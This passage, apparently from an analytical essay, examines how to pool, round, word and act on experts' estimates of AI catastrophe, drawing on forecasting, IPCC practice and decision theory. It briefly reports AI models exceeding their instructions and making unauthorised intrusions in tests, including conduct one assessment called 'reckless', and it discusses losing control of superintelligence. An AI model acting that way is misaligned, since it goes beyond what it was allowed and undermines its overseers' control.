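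But averaging probabilities gives different answers depending on whether evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose the three experts learn of an incident to which they all give a likelihood ratio of 3. If they update first, their credences become 0.3%, 13.6% and 75%, with a mean of 29.6%. If the panel averages their original credences first and then updates the resulting 18.4%, it gets 40.3%. An AI company could therefore influence the official figure by publishing a worrying test result the day before the panel meets rather than the day after. The geometric rule gives 10.1% either way, because multiplying every expert's odds by 3 also multiplies their geometric mean by 3.

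Copying one chosen expert and ignoring the rest is the only rule that treats events separately, preserves complete agreement, and does not depend on when the evidence arrives. By the theorem, any rule with the first two properties must be a weighted average, and a weighted average of two or more experts lacks the third. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) had already surveyed the mathematical work on pooling. Dietrich and List conclude that no single rule suits every case.

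Averaging also creates a dependence between events that every expert considers independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two premises a 20% chance, another gives each 80%, and both consider the premises independent. The first expert then gives a 4% chance that both premises are true and the second gives 64%, for an average of 34%. Multiplying the average for each premise, 50%, gives only 25%. A panel that estimated the risk from Carlsmith's premises could report either kind of figure. The 34% is easier to defend, because if the more worried expert turns out to be right about one premise, we have a reason to trust that expert about the other.

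Experts may also misreport their credences to influence the result. Under the geometric rule, the expert who believes 5% could claim 12.7% and raise the pooled figure from 3.6% to 5%. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* proves that, except in trivial cases, every rule that preserves agreement and doesn't simply follow one person can be manipulated this way. The median resists manipulation on a single yes-or-no question, but medians for several related events may not sum as probabilities should.

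### Pushing the pooled figure towards an extreme

All three rules keep the pooled probability of a yes-or-no event within the range of the experts' estimates, which can be a mistake if the experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Two experts each see one toss, which lands heads, so each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Every rule pools these estimates to 2/3. But if the experts saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the correct probability is 3/4.

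Forecasters correct pooled estimates by extremizing them, which means pushing them away from the credence the experts started with. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes geometric pooling followed by extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random errors also push averages towards 50%, because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. For example, if three people should all say 1%, but one is too low by a factor of five and another is too high by the same factor, their estimates of 0.2%, 1% and 5% average 2.1%.

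Extremizing can be wrong when experts share information. If the two experts saw the same toss, 2/3 is already correct. Now suppose that both watched the same three heads, and each then privately saw a different toss land tails. Each has seen three heads and one tail, and again says 2/3. Together they have seen three heads and two tails, so the right answer is 4/7, or 57%. The right way to combine the same two reports can therefore give 75%, 67% or 57%, and we can't tell which from the reports alone. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that shared information can require a correction in the opposite direction, and notes that such sharing is common because experts often have similar training and use similar models.

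AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. The pooled probability of catastrophe will be too high if many of them also have private reasons to feel reassured, such as a model that behaved well in their own work, and too low if many have seen alarming results that their companies haven't published.

Extremizing also requires a starting credence. If the experts all started with odds s and their pooled odds are o, the corrected odds are s × (o/s)^k. When k is 1, this is the ordinary geometric rule. When k equals the number of experts, it is what Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling, which treats the experts' evidence as entirely separate. The table applies the formula to the estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

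| Strength of the correction (k) | Experts started at 1% | Started at 10% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.4% | 0.005% |

Extremizing usually means pushing any estimate below 50% towards zero, as if everyone had started at 50%. That is reasonable for many questions about elections, but hard to justify for an event that has never happened. People disagree about the starting credence for AI catastrophe, so a panel that extremized its estimate could get a strongly reassuring or seriously alarming figure from the same answers, depending on which starting credence it chose.

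### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The rules so far weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. Colson and Cooke present it in *Expert Elicitation* as the "classical model".

The experts estimate quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low estimate, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high estimate.

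The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. An expert whose counts are 2, 9, 8 and 1 scores about 0.83, while an overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get about 6,000 times the weight of the second. Because weights can differ this much, a few people usually determine the result.

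Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. Defenders of Cooke's method reply with tests in which they set the weights using some of the questions and score the pooled forecast on the others. This reply is fair when the test questions resemble the question of interest, as they can for a volcano or a nuclear plant.

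For AI, organisers could test experts on results that a company has not yet published. They might ask in what share of test runs a new model exceeded its instructions, how long it would take outsiders to break its safeguards, or how many unauthorised intrusions companies will report next year. These questions would be a good test of whether an expert understands current systems, but not of whether the expert can tell how a system would behave if it could defeat any attempt to control it, or how governments would respond. An expert can also be well calibrated about the middle 90% of possible values and still have no idea whether an unlikely event has a probability of 3% or 0.03%.

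Accuracy in the 2022 tournament had little relation to views on extinction. If that is generally true, Cooke's method would put most of the weight on a few accurate forecasters whose p(doom) might be almost anything.

Giving each person a single weight also ignores that people know more about some subjects than others. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes a labour economist and a property economist on a central bank committee who estimate whether an interest rate rise would have only a limited effect on their two markets. Each gives a 90% probability to a limited effect in their own market, 10% in the other's, and 9% in both. Any weighted average of their estimates for both markets is therefore 9%, an agreement Hill calls spurious. If we instead trust each economist on their own market and treat the two effects as independent, the probability is 81%.

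An AI engineer and a political scientist could both report a 9% risk for opposite reasons. The engineer might put the chance that alignment fails at 90% and the chance that governments then fail to intervene in time at 10%, while the political scientist reverses those numbers. One could weight the experts differently for different events, but Dietrich and List point out that the pooled probabilities may then fail to add up. Hill instead asks how confident each expert is in each judgement, sets aside the less confident judgements so that the rest don't contradict one another, and builds the group's opinion from those.

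### Experts with different models of the world

Averaging makes sense when experts use the same model and their estimates differ because of small errors or minor differences in evidence. It makes less sense when they disagree about how the world works, a problem Keith (1996) raised in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* for climate research. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, generally prefers to show the range of judgements, since a combined figure "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment" if the experts' models are very different.

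The sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12% and 20%. The average of these estimates is about 10%, which happens to match the figure Hinton called reasonable, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 1.7%. Neither group's view of AI supports either figure.

Another problem is that the average depends on whom the organisers invite. Morgan selects experts to cover all the main schools of thought, not to represent how many people belong to each. At those values, the average would be 4.1% with four sceptics and one concerned expert, but 16% with one sceptic and four concerned experts.

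Morgan also warns against pooling estimates before putting them into a non-linear model, one in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. Suppose two experts put the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%. Averaging these gives 5.05% a year, or a 40% risk over ten years. If we instead calculate each expert's ten-year risk first, we get 1% and 65%, which average 33%. Averaging the annual risks first would therefore overstate the panel's ten-year risk by seven percentage points.

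One alternative is to publish every estimate, and another is to group the estimates by the view behind them, so that a government can see what follows if AI progress is slow or if alignment is very hard. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, also recommends analysing different schools of thought separately. For AI, grouping seems better than a bare list because readers can compare each group's assumptions with new evidence.

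A panel can also keep all the estimates as a credal set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities* that such a set avoids the earlier conflict because it treats events separately, preserves agreement and gives the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. In the example, an incident with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the range from 0.1–50% to 0.3–75% in either order.

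The statistician Robert Nau objected that adding opinions to such a set can widen it but never narrow it. A thousand careful experts at 5% would not change a range set by one person at 0.1% and another at 50%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that the set represents what the experts agree on before they investigate further, and that the group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence. This is a good answer for researchers planning a joint study, but it is less helpful to a minister who wants to know whether the person at 50% is an outlier. The minister would learn more from the full list of estimates.

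### What readers do with a range

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, report that policymakers and journalists tend to turn ranges into one number by taking the mean, the median or one of the ends. The midpoint of a range of 0.1% to 50% is 25%, higher than any of the three pooling rules would give, and a newspaper might report only the 50%. Rowe and Beard add that a wide range may lead people to ignore a risk because so little seems to be known about it, even though a high upper limit is a reason to pay it more attention.

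Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, accepts that policymakers want a single figure but says they do not commonly need one. He says they should not "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements". One of his examples is a survey that asked ocean scientists whether global warming will shut down a major Atlantic current.

Withholding a number won't stop people from calculating one, though Morgan is right that wanting a number doesn't make it meaningful. A panel could publish the individual estimates and the reasons for them, followed by a pooled figure and the rule that produced it. Readers who dislike the rule could then apply a different one to those estimates, which they couldn't do if an official had averaged them privately.

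### Pooling people and pooling grounds

Experts who state a number have already combined arguments, observations and testimony in their heads. Pooling their estimates can cancel some individual errors, but it doesn't show how each expert combined the evidence or whether they did it well. One expert might reach 5% by starting at 2% and finding the evidence mildly alarming, while another might start at 50% and find it very reassuring. Every pooling rule treats these two experts alike. Pooling therefore hides the problem of combining different kinds of evidence more than it solves it.

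The geometric rule partly solves this problem because a panel can apply it to each ground separately. In the earlier invented example, two people started at 2% and ended at 15.5% and 75%. Pooling their final odds gives 43%. Pooling their likelihood ratios separately gives 5.5 for the argument (from 3 and 10), 3.2 for the incident (from 2 and 5) and 2.1 for the testimony (from 1.5 and 3). Multiplying the starting odds by these pooled ratios gives 43% again. Comparing the two people's ratios for each ground also lets the panel see that they disagree most about the argument.

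This method can also remove double counting. If the testimony each person counted as evidence was just the other's warning, both opinions are already in the pool and the panel should leave the testimony out, which lowers the pooled figure from 43% to 26%. The panel couldn't have made this correction from the final answers of 15.5% and 75% alone. But the method still requires each person to assign a likelihood ratio to a theoretical argument, and pooling two such ratios doesn't make either better founded.

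## Words, rounded figures and confidence ratings

Suppose a panel pools its members' estimates and gets an 11.8% chance of AI catastrophe this century. It could publish 11.8%, round it to 10%, or give a range such as 3% to 30%. It could also call catastrophe "unlikely", or say "about 10%, from limited evidence on which experts disagree". Researchers have tested how readers understand most of these forms and how much accuracy some of them lose, though on more ordinary subjects than AI catastrophe.

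### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalled in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but other members of the board that produced such estimates, who had agreed on the wording, gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*

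Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Its author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Listeners could likewise misread Christiano's "high risk" of an AI takeover and "meaningful risk" of losing control.

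Kent's essay argued that analysts should use a few expressions consistently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does this by publishing a table that assigns a probability range to each term. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested whether the public understands the terms as the panel intends, using 25 samples from 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University's summary. Printing the numerical range next to the words helped considerably, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the table. Budescu later proposed that authors also be allowed to print a narrower range when the data justify one, such as "likely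 (65%–75%)" (Budescu, 2016).

Small probabilities matter more for AI, and people tend to overestimate them when they are expressed in words. A 2026 review, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. If people misread warnings about AI in the same way, a sceptic who called extinction "rare" or "unlikely" could leave readers more worried than Hubinger's 10% would. But the size of the error varies, as Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%.

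Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. "Extinction is unlikely" draws attention to the reasons it won't happen, and "there is a small probability of extinction" to the reasons it might. The IPCC recommends negative phrases like "unlikely" for improbable outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of phrase in research with more than 4,000 UK residents. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports that some of the IPCC's wording made the public think that scientists were divided and their predictions extreme or implausible. An AI expert who says "unlikely" to avoid causing alarm may therefore unintentionally weaken the warning.

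Readers can also misinterpret ratings on a scale of one to five. European avalanche services use a five-level scale on which the danger is supposed to rise exponentially. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked users in Scotland how likely someone crossing a steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The average answers were 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%, which rise in roughly equal steps. Only about 11% of the users gave answers that rose by a larger amount at each step. The forecasters also disagreed about what the words meant, and 10 of 19 took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

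A five-level rating for AI catastrophe would have to cover estimates from 0.1% or below to 50% or above. Each level would need to represent probabilities several times higher than the level below it, but readers would probably assume the levels were evenly spaced. Printing a numerical range beside each level would help, but then the rating would add little to the numbers.

### What rounding costs

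Critics of precise figures often say that the extra digits are noise. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

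Seven bins correspond to a vocabulary like the one US intelligence agencies recommend, and three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that the analyst thinks a claim is more likely true than false. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, where a higher score is worse.

| Rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
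|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, narrower near 0% and 100% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bins | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bins | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The losses are small for most people as long as there are seven bins. They look large for superforecasters partly because their scores were already so close to zero that a small absolute change is a large percentage. The average superforecaster's accuracy stopped improving reliably beyond about 11 levels of probability, which is much too coarse to separate 10% from 11%. Education and numeracy barely predicted who benefited from precision, but an hour's training in probability helped.

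For a rare catastrophe, the lowest bin matters most. With seven equal bins, it runs from 0% to 14%, so a sceptic's 0.12% and Carlsmith's original 5% would both be rounded to 7%, although their odds differ by a factor of more than 40. Rounding forecasts in this bin made superforecasters' scores 32% worse at the median. For all forecasters together, it improved the median score by 0.5% but made the mean 3.4% worse. Many people who forecast 2% seem to have no good reason to prefer it to 7%, but the best forecasters often do.

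These results don't show whether anyone can distinguish 2% from 7% for AI catastrophe. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and every question had an answer. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to forecast in words, but rounded numerical forecasts afterwards, because nobody can score a phrase such as "high confidence" without first deciding whether it means 70% or 90%. The study is good evidence that precise judgements about complicated political events can be meaningful, but much weaker evidence that this holds for unprecedented events.

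A better way to round small probabilities is to use a scale on which each step multiplies the odds by between three and four, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The panel's 11.8% would become 10%, and the sceptic's 0.12% would become 0.1%, so the rounded figures would still show their disagreement. Few people have evidence about AI catastrophe that would justify finer steps, because small errors in likelihood ratios compound quickly.

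### The decimals in 2.76%

In 2025, one writer published every step of a calculation that put p(doom) by 2040 at 2.76%. The writer first estimated the chances that various arguments against catastrophe were correct, which gave 30.63%. They then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments did not seem to be panicking.

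The last three numbers are likelihood ratios, which should multiply the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.442. Multiplying those odds by all three ratios gives 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%, so even the first digit of 2.76% was wrong by the writer's own assumptions.

The inputs affect the answer more than this mistake does. If the ratio for the superforecasters were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the corrected answer would be about 2%, and at 0.3 it would be 5.6%. The writer chose these ratios by judgement and believed before starting that the answer lay between 1% and 5%. "A few percent" would have been an accurate report of the result.

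Decimals are still useful in intermediate steps, because rounding at every stage can introduce errors and readers need the exact inputs to reproduce a calculation and find its mistakes. But a reader who sees only the final 2.76% may reasonably assume that the author had a reason to rule out 2.5% and 3%.

### Whether a range costs trust

Experts sometimes give a single number because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this fear. In the first experiment, one group read that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group saw the same figure with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure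 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly affected trust in its source. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. One plausible reason is that readers told only that a figure is uncertain have to guess how uncertain it is, and some guess badly. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the number or its source.

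The third experiment is more relevant to AI because it used a much wider range. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Giving only the range significantly reduced trust in the figures, but giving it with the central figure did not. This favours writing "about 10%, and possibly anywhere from 2% to 40%" over "2% to 40%".

However, statisticians measure unemployment, and the range comes from a known sampling method. Nobody has a comparable method for AI catastrophe, and some experts' estimates are hundreds of times higher than others'. A more recent review in health research, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), also finds that words may reduce trust more than ranges do and that the effects are fairly small, but it adds that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

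Another 2025 study, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, used randomized trials in Norway and the United States to test ways of reporting uncertainty about whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In Norway, a margin of error combined with a plain-language statement of uncertainty made the information seem less trustworthy. The effect in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. Reporting uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases, which is sensible if they had become less sure that glasses work. A wide range for the size of the danger should instead make people more likely to take precautions.

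### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, explain the procedure, which has three main steps:

1. The authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also judge the agreement as low, medium or high.
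2. If the evidence and agreement are good enough, the authors combine them into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report just that and go no further.
3. If they can estimate a probability and their confidence is high, they may give a likelihood, either as a number or as one of seven terms. These run from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) through "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "unlikely" (0–33%) up to "virtually certain" (99–100%).

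Like Kant, the panel thinks some questions shouldn't be answered with a number. But Kant ruled out numbers wherever the grounds were of different kinds, while the panel treats variety as a strength. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence agree. They accept theory, data, models and expert judgement as evidence, and allow a likelihood to be based on a survey of experts. By their standard, the heterogeneous grounds for AI catastrophe wouldn't rule out a number if they were plentiful and led experts to similar conclusions.

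The evidence on AI catastrophe is currently limited, since much of it concerns systems far weaker than the systems people fear, and agreement is low. For example, the estimates of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 100. The guidance allows authors to assign confidence, where possible, if they can give at least an order of magnitude, and here the experts can't agree on one. Authors who applied this rule strictly would therefore report "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the danger depends on and which signs to watch for, but they would not give a probability.

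That report would be honest, but it would leave out what many readers most want to know. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is severe or irreversible, and they encourage authors to describe such outcomes in words when they can't give numbers. They also suggest judging causes and effects separately, because people may be confident about what would follow from an event without knowing whether it will happen. Christiano, for example, says that people will lose control if they build superintelligence without better alignment. A panel could rate its confidence in that claim without agreeing on the chance that anyone will build such a system.

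The guidance also forbids authors to write "about as likely as not", which is the term for probabilities between 33% and 66%, when they mean that they don't know. Bolzano used urns to draw a similar distinction, and Lohn's separate figure for ignorance has the same purpose.

Rowe and Beard recommend adding the IPCC's confidence ratings to estimates of existential risk. An expert could then give a probability for an asteroid impact with high confidence and one for AI with low confidence. This is less strict than the IPCC's guidance, under which authors should generally have high confidence before they state a probability. But the IPCC has not always insisted on that. Its 2013 report said with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere.

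Readers easily confuse confidence with probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can say so with very high confidence. Professionals also mix the two up. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a guide to words for probability, but according to Friedman and colleagues, its key judgements used none of them. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or just had less evidence for it.

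Climate reports have attracted similar complaints. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* objects that adding "(high confidence)" to a general statement can seem like another way of saying "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both*, a 2020 study of three IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. In a report on AI, readers could easily take "10% (low confidence)" to mean that the risk is low. Writing out what the rating means would be safer, for example "about 10%, but the evidence is limited and other experts give figures from 0.1% to 50%".

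The panel's words for likelihood would be less useful than its ratings of evidence. "Very unlikely" covers both 0.12% and 5%, and "unlikely" covers those and Hubinger's 10%. Experts who disagree about most of what matters for policy could therefore all agree that AI catastrophe is unlikely.

### Borrowed authority

Hubinger's post led two critics to argue against giving the public any number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists who gave figures for COVID-19 could compare it with earlier outbreaks, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting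 the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that the number rests on the speaker's reputation instead of data, and that averaging many such numbers produces another baseless one.

Intelligence agencies have avoided numbers for much the same reason. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The worry is fair, since a percentage looks the same whether it comes from a century of flight records or one person's intuition.

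But readers still rely on a researcher's authority when the number is left out. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and warn people. If Hubinger had written only that AI posed a serious risk to everyone's life, readers would still have relied on Hubinger's position at Anthropic, and they would have had to guess how serious the risk was. Kent's colleagues, interpreting a similar phrase, guessed anything from 20% to 80%. A number also gives critics something specific to dispute. Huang could object to Hinton's 10 to 20%, but almost nobody could show that "a meaningful risk" was wrong, because nearly any probability is compatible with it.

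Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, whether it is given in words or numbers, but numbers reveal disagreement. Two experts who both say "serious risk" may discover, when they give figures, that one means 1% and the other 50%, and they can then ask each other why.

Readers can misuse a clear figure too. Shendruk describes Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger had written "within the next decade". Speakers may also choose a number for a purpose that readers don't know about. Rowe and Beard discuss Martin Hellman, a nuclear risk researcher who published a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next century. They interpret the 10% as a low figure that governments might agree to act on, not his best estimate, and recommend that experts state what a probability is for. Hubinger's ">10%" would have been more informative if he had said whether it was a cautious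 minimum or a rough central guess.

Official and company reports can avoid the objection by giving numbers only for what people have measured. Anthropic's September assessment of its models' intrusions partly did this. It gave percentages for how often the models misbehaved in tests, but judged Mythos 5's conduct with a word, "reckless". The International AI Safety Report's finding about current systems and loss of control, as Axios described it, was also in words. People with very different p(doom)s can accept such statements because they concern existing systems. Readers who want to know about future systems must work out for themselves what a rate of misbehaviour in tests implies about the risk of catastrophe, and they usually know less about that than the people who ran the tests.

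## What a decision needs from an estimate

A government deciding whether to fund safety research or restrict AI needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the measure. The difference between 10% and 11% may not matter. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves p × L on average, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than C/L.

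In the earlier invented example, careful people reached credences anywhere from 2% to 75%. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, the threshold for supporting it is a 1% probability, so everyone in that range should support it without needing to resolve their disagreement. If it costs $10 billion, the threshold is 10%, so the person at 75% should support it and the person at 2% should oppose it.

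### Thresholds for cheap and expensive measures

Few measures would remove all of the risk. A measure that removes a share r of it is worth its cost C when the probability p exceeds C/(r × L), where L is the loss from the catastrophe. The measures in the table are invented. The thresholds are based on a value of $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, which makes extinction a loss of $8 quadrillion. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% come from the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration, and are treated here as probabilities of extinction.

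| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays above | At 0.12% | At 20% | At 2% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $100 billion | 10% | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict licensing | $10 trillion | 25% | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long ban | $200 trillion | 50% | 5% | No | Yes | Unsettled |

Both groups should fund the research, and their disagreement matters only for the expensive measures. The thresholds also depend heavily on the share of the risk that a measure removes, which people rarely state alongside their p(doom). If the research removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold would rise to 1.25% and the sceptics should oppose it.

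This calculation needs the probability of catastrophe if the measure is not taken. Someone who expects governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid might put the chance of a collision near zero, but that estimate assumes the deflection, so it is not a reason to skip it. Likewise, a low p(doom) that already allows for future safety work is not a reason to skip that work.

A researcher in probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis engineers use for nuclear plants, has proposed that analysts first work out the probabilities at which the decision would change, then roughly estimate the range of plausible probabilities. If the decision changes only at 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between them, the analysis is finished. Otherwise, they ask whether more work is worthwhile. If it is, they split the question into parts, give each to the relevant specialists, and repeat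 the procedure for each part.

The value of further research can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose the probability of the $100 billion loss is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so the government should pay for the $10 billion measure. If a study could first reveal which figure was right, there would be a 50% chance that it was 2%, in which case the government would skip the measure and accept an expected loss of $2 billion instead of paying $10 billion. A 50% chance of saving $8 billion makes the study worth up to $4 billion. But this calculation requires a probability for each value in the range, and people who report a range often do so because they can't assign those probabilities.

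### Rules for choosing with a range

Someone with a single credence can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. In a credal set, that option can differ from one credence to another, so someone with a credal set also needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the government can also buy a half-measure, which costs $8 billion and halves the probability of the $100 billion loss. The table gives the expected loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the measure.

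| Option | If p is 2% | If p is 10% | If p is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 10 | 75 |
| Half-measure | 9 | 13 | 45.5 |
| Full measure | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the set. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds this rule plausible because it doesn't rank two options when their order depends on which probability is used. In the table, no option is better than another at every probability from 2% to 75%, so the government may choose any of the three.

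The liberal rule allows an option only if it is the best available according to at least one member. The half-measure isn't the best at any probability, so the rule excludes it. The government may still choose either of the other options, and the rule doesn't help it decide between them.

A third possibility is to judge each option by its worst expected result, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The worst expected loss is 75 for doing nothing, 45.5 for the half-measure and 10 for the full measure, so the government should buy the full measure. This rule gives a definite answer, but one that depends entirely on the upper limit of the range. With an upper limit of 9%, the government should do nothing, and with 11% it should pay $10 billion for the full measure.

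### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argued that no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person must have precise credences. The argument uses two bets on the same claim, which here can be that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people by 2030.

- Bet A pays $15 if there is no such disaster and loses $10 if there is.
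- Bet B pays $15 if there is such a disaster and loses $10 if there isn't.

The person knows that both offers are coming, one straight after the other, and learns nothing about AI in between. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

Bet A is worth taking for someone whose credence in the disaster is below 60%, and Bet B for someone whose credence is above 40%. Everyone with a precise credence should therefore accept at least one of them. Someone with a range of 2% to 75% may refuse Bet A because the disaster might be 75% likely, and then refuse Bet B because it might be only 2% likely. They end up with nothing, when accepting both bets would have guaranteed them $5. The maximality and liberal rules allow both refusals, and the worst-case rule requires them if it is applied to each bet separately.

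A government could make the same mistake. It might block a valuable AI product because the danger could be great, and a month later refuse to buy safety equipment because the danger could be slight. A respectable estimate would support each refusal, but if the gains and losses are like those in the bets, approving the product and buying the equipment would have left the country better off whether or not the danger was real.

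Elga considers several ways to avoid the double refusal, including betting as if the credence were the midpoint of the range. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would then pay exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify that price.

Another response is that choosing narrows the range, so that refusing Bet A leaves only credences of 60% or more. Elga objects that people would then become more confident of rain just by putting on a raincoat.

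The most natural repair is for anyone who refuses Bet A to plan to accept Bet B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally decides on Bet B, she stands to win or lose the same sums whether she just refused Bet A or never heard of it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in the first case but let her refuse it in the second.

Levi thought that people could have good reasons for refusing to give a number, and he accepted that a rational person might turn down both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga's argument doesn't establish what it needs to. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's argument relies on overly strong assumptions about rationality, and that people with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of decisions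 without meeting those assumptions.

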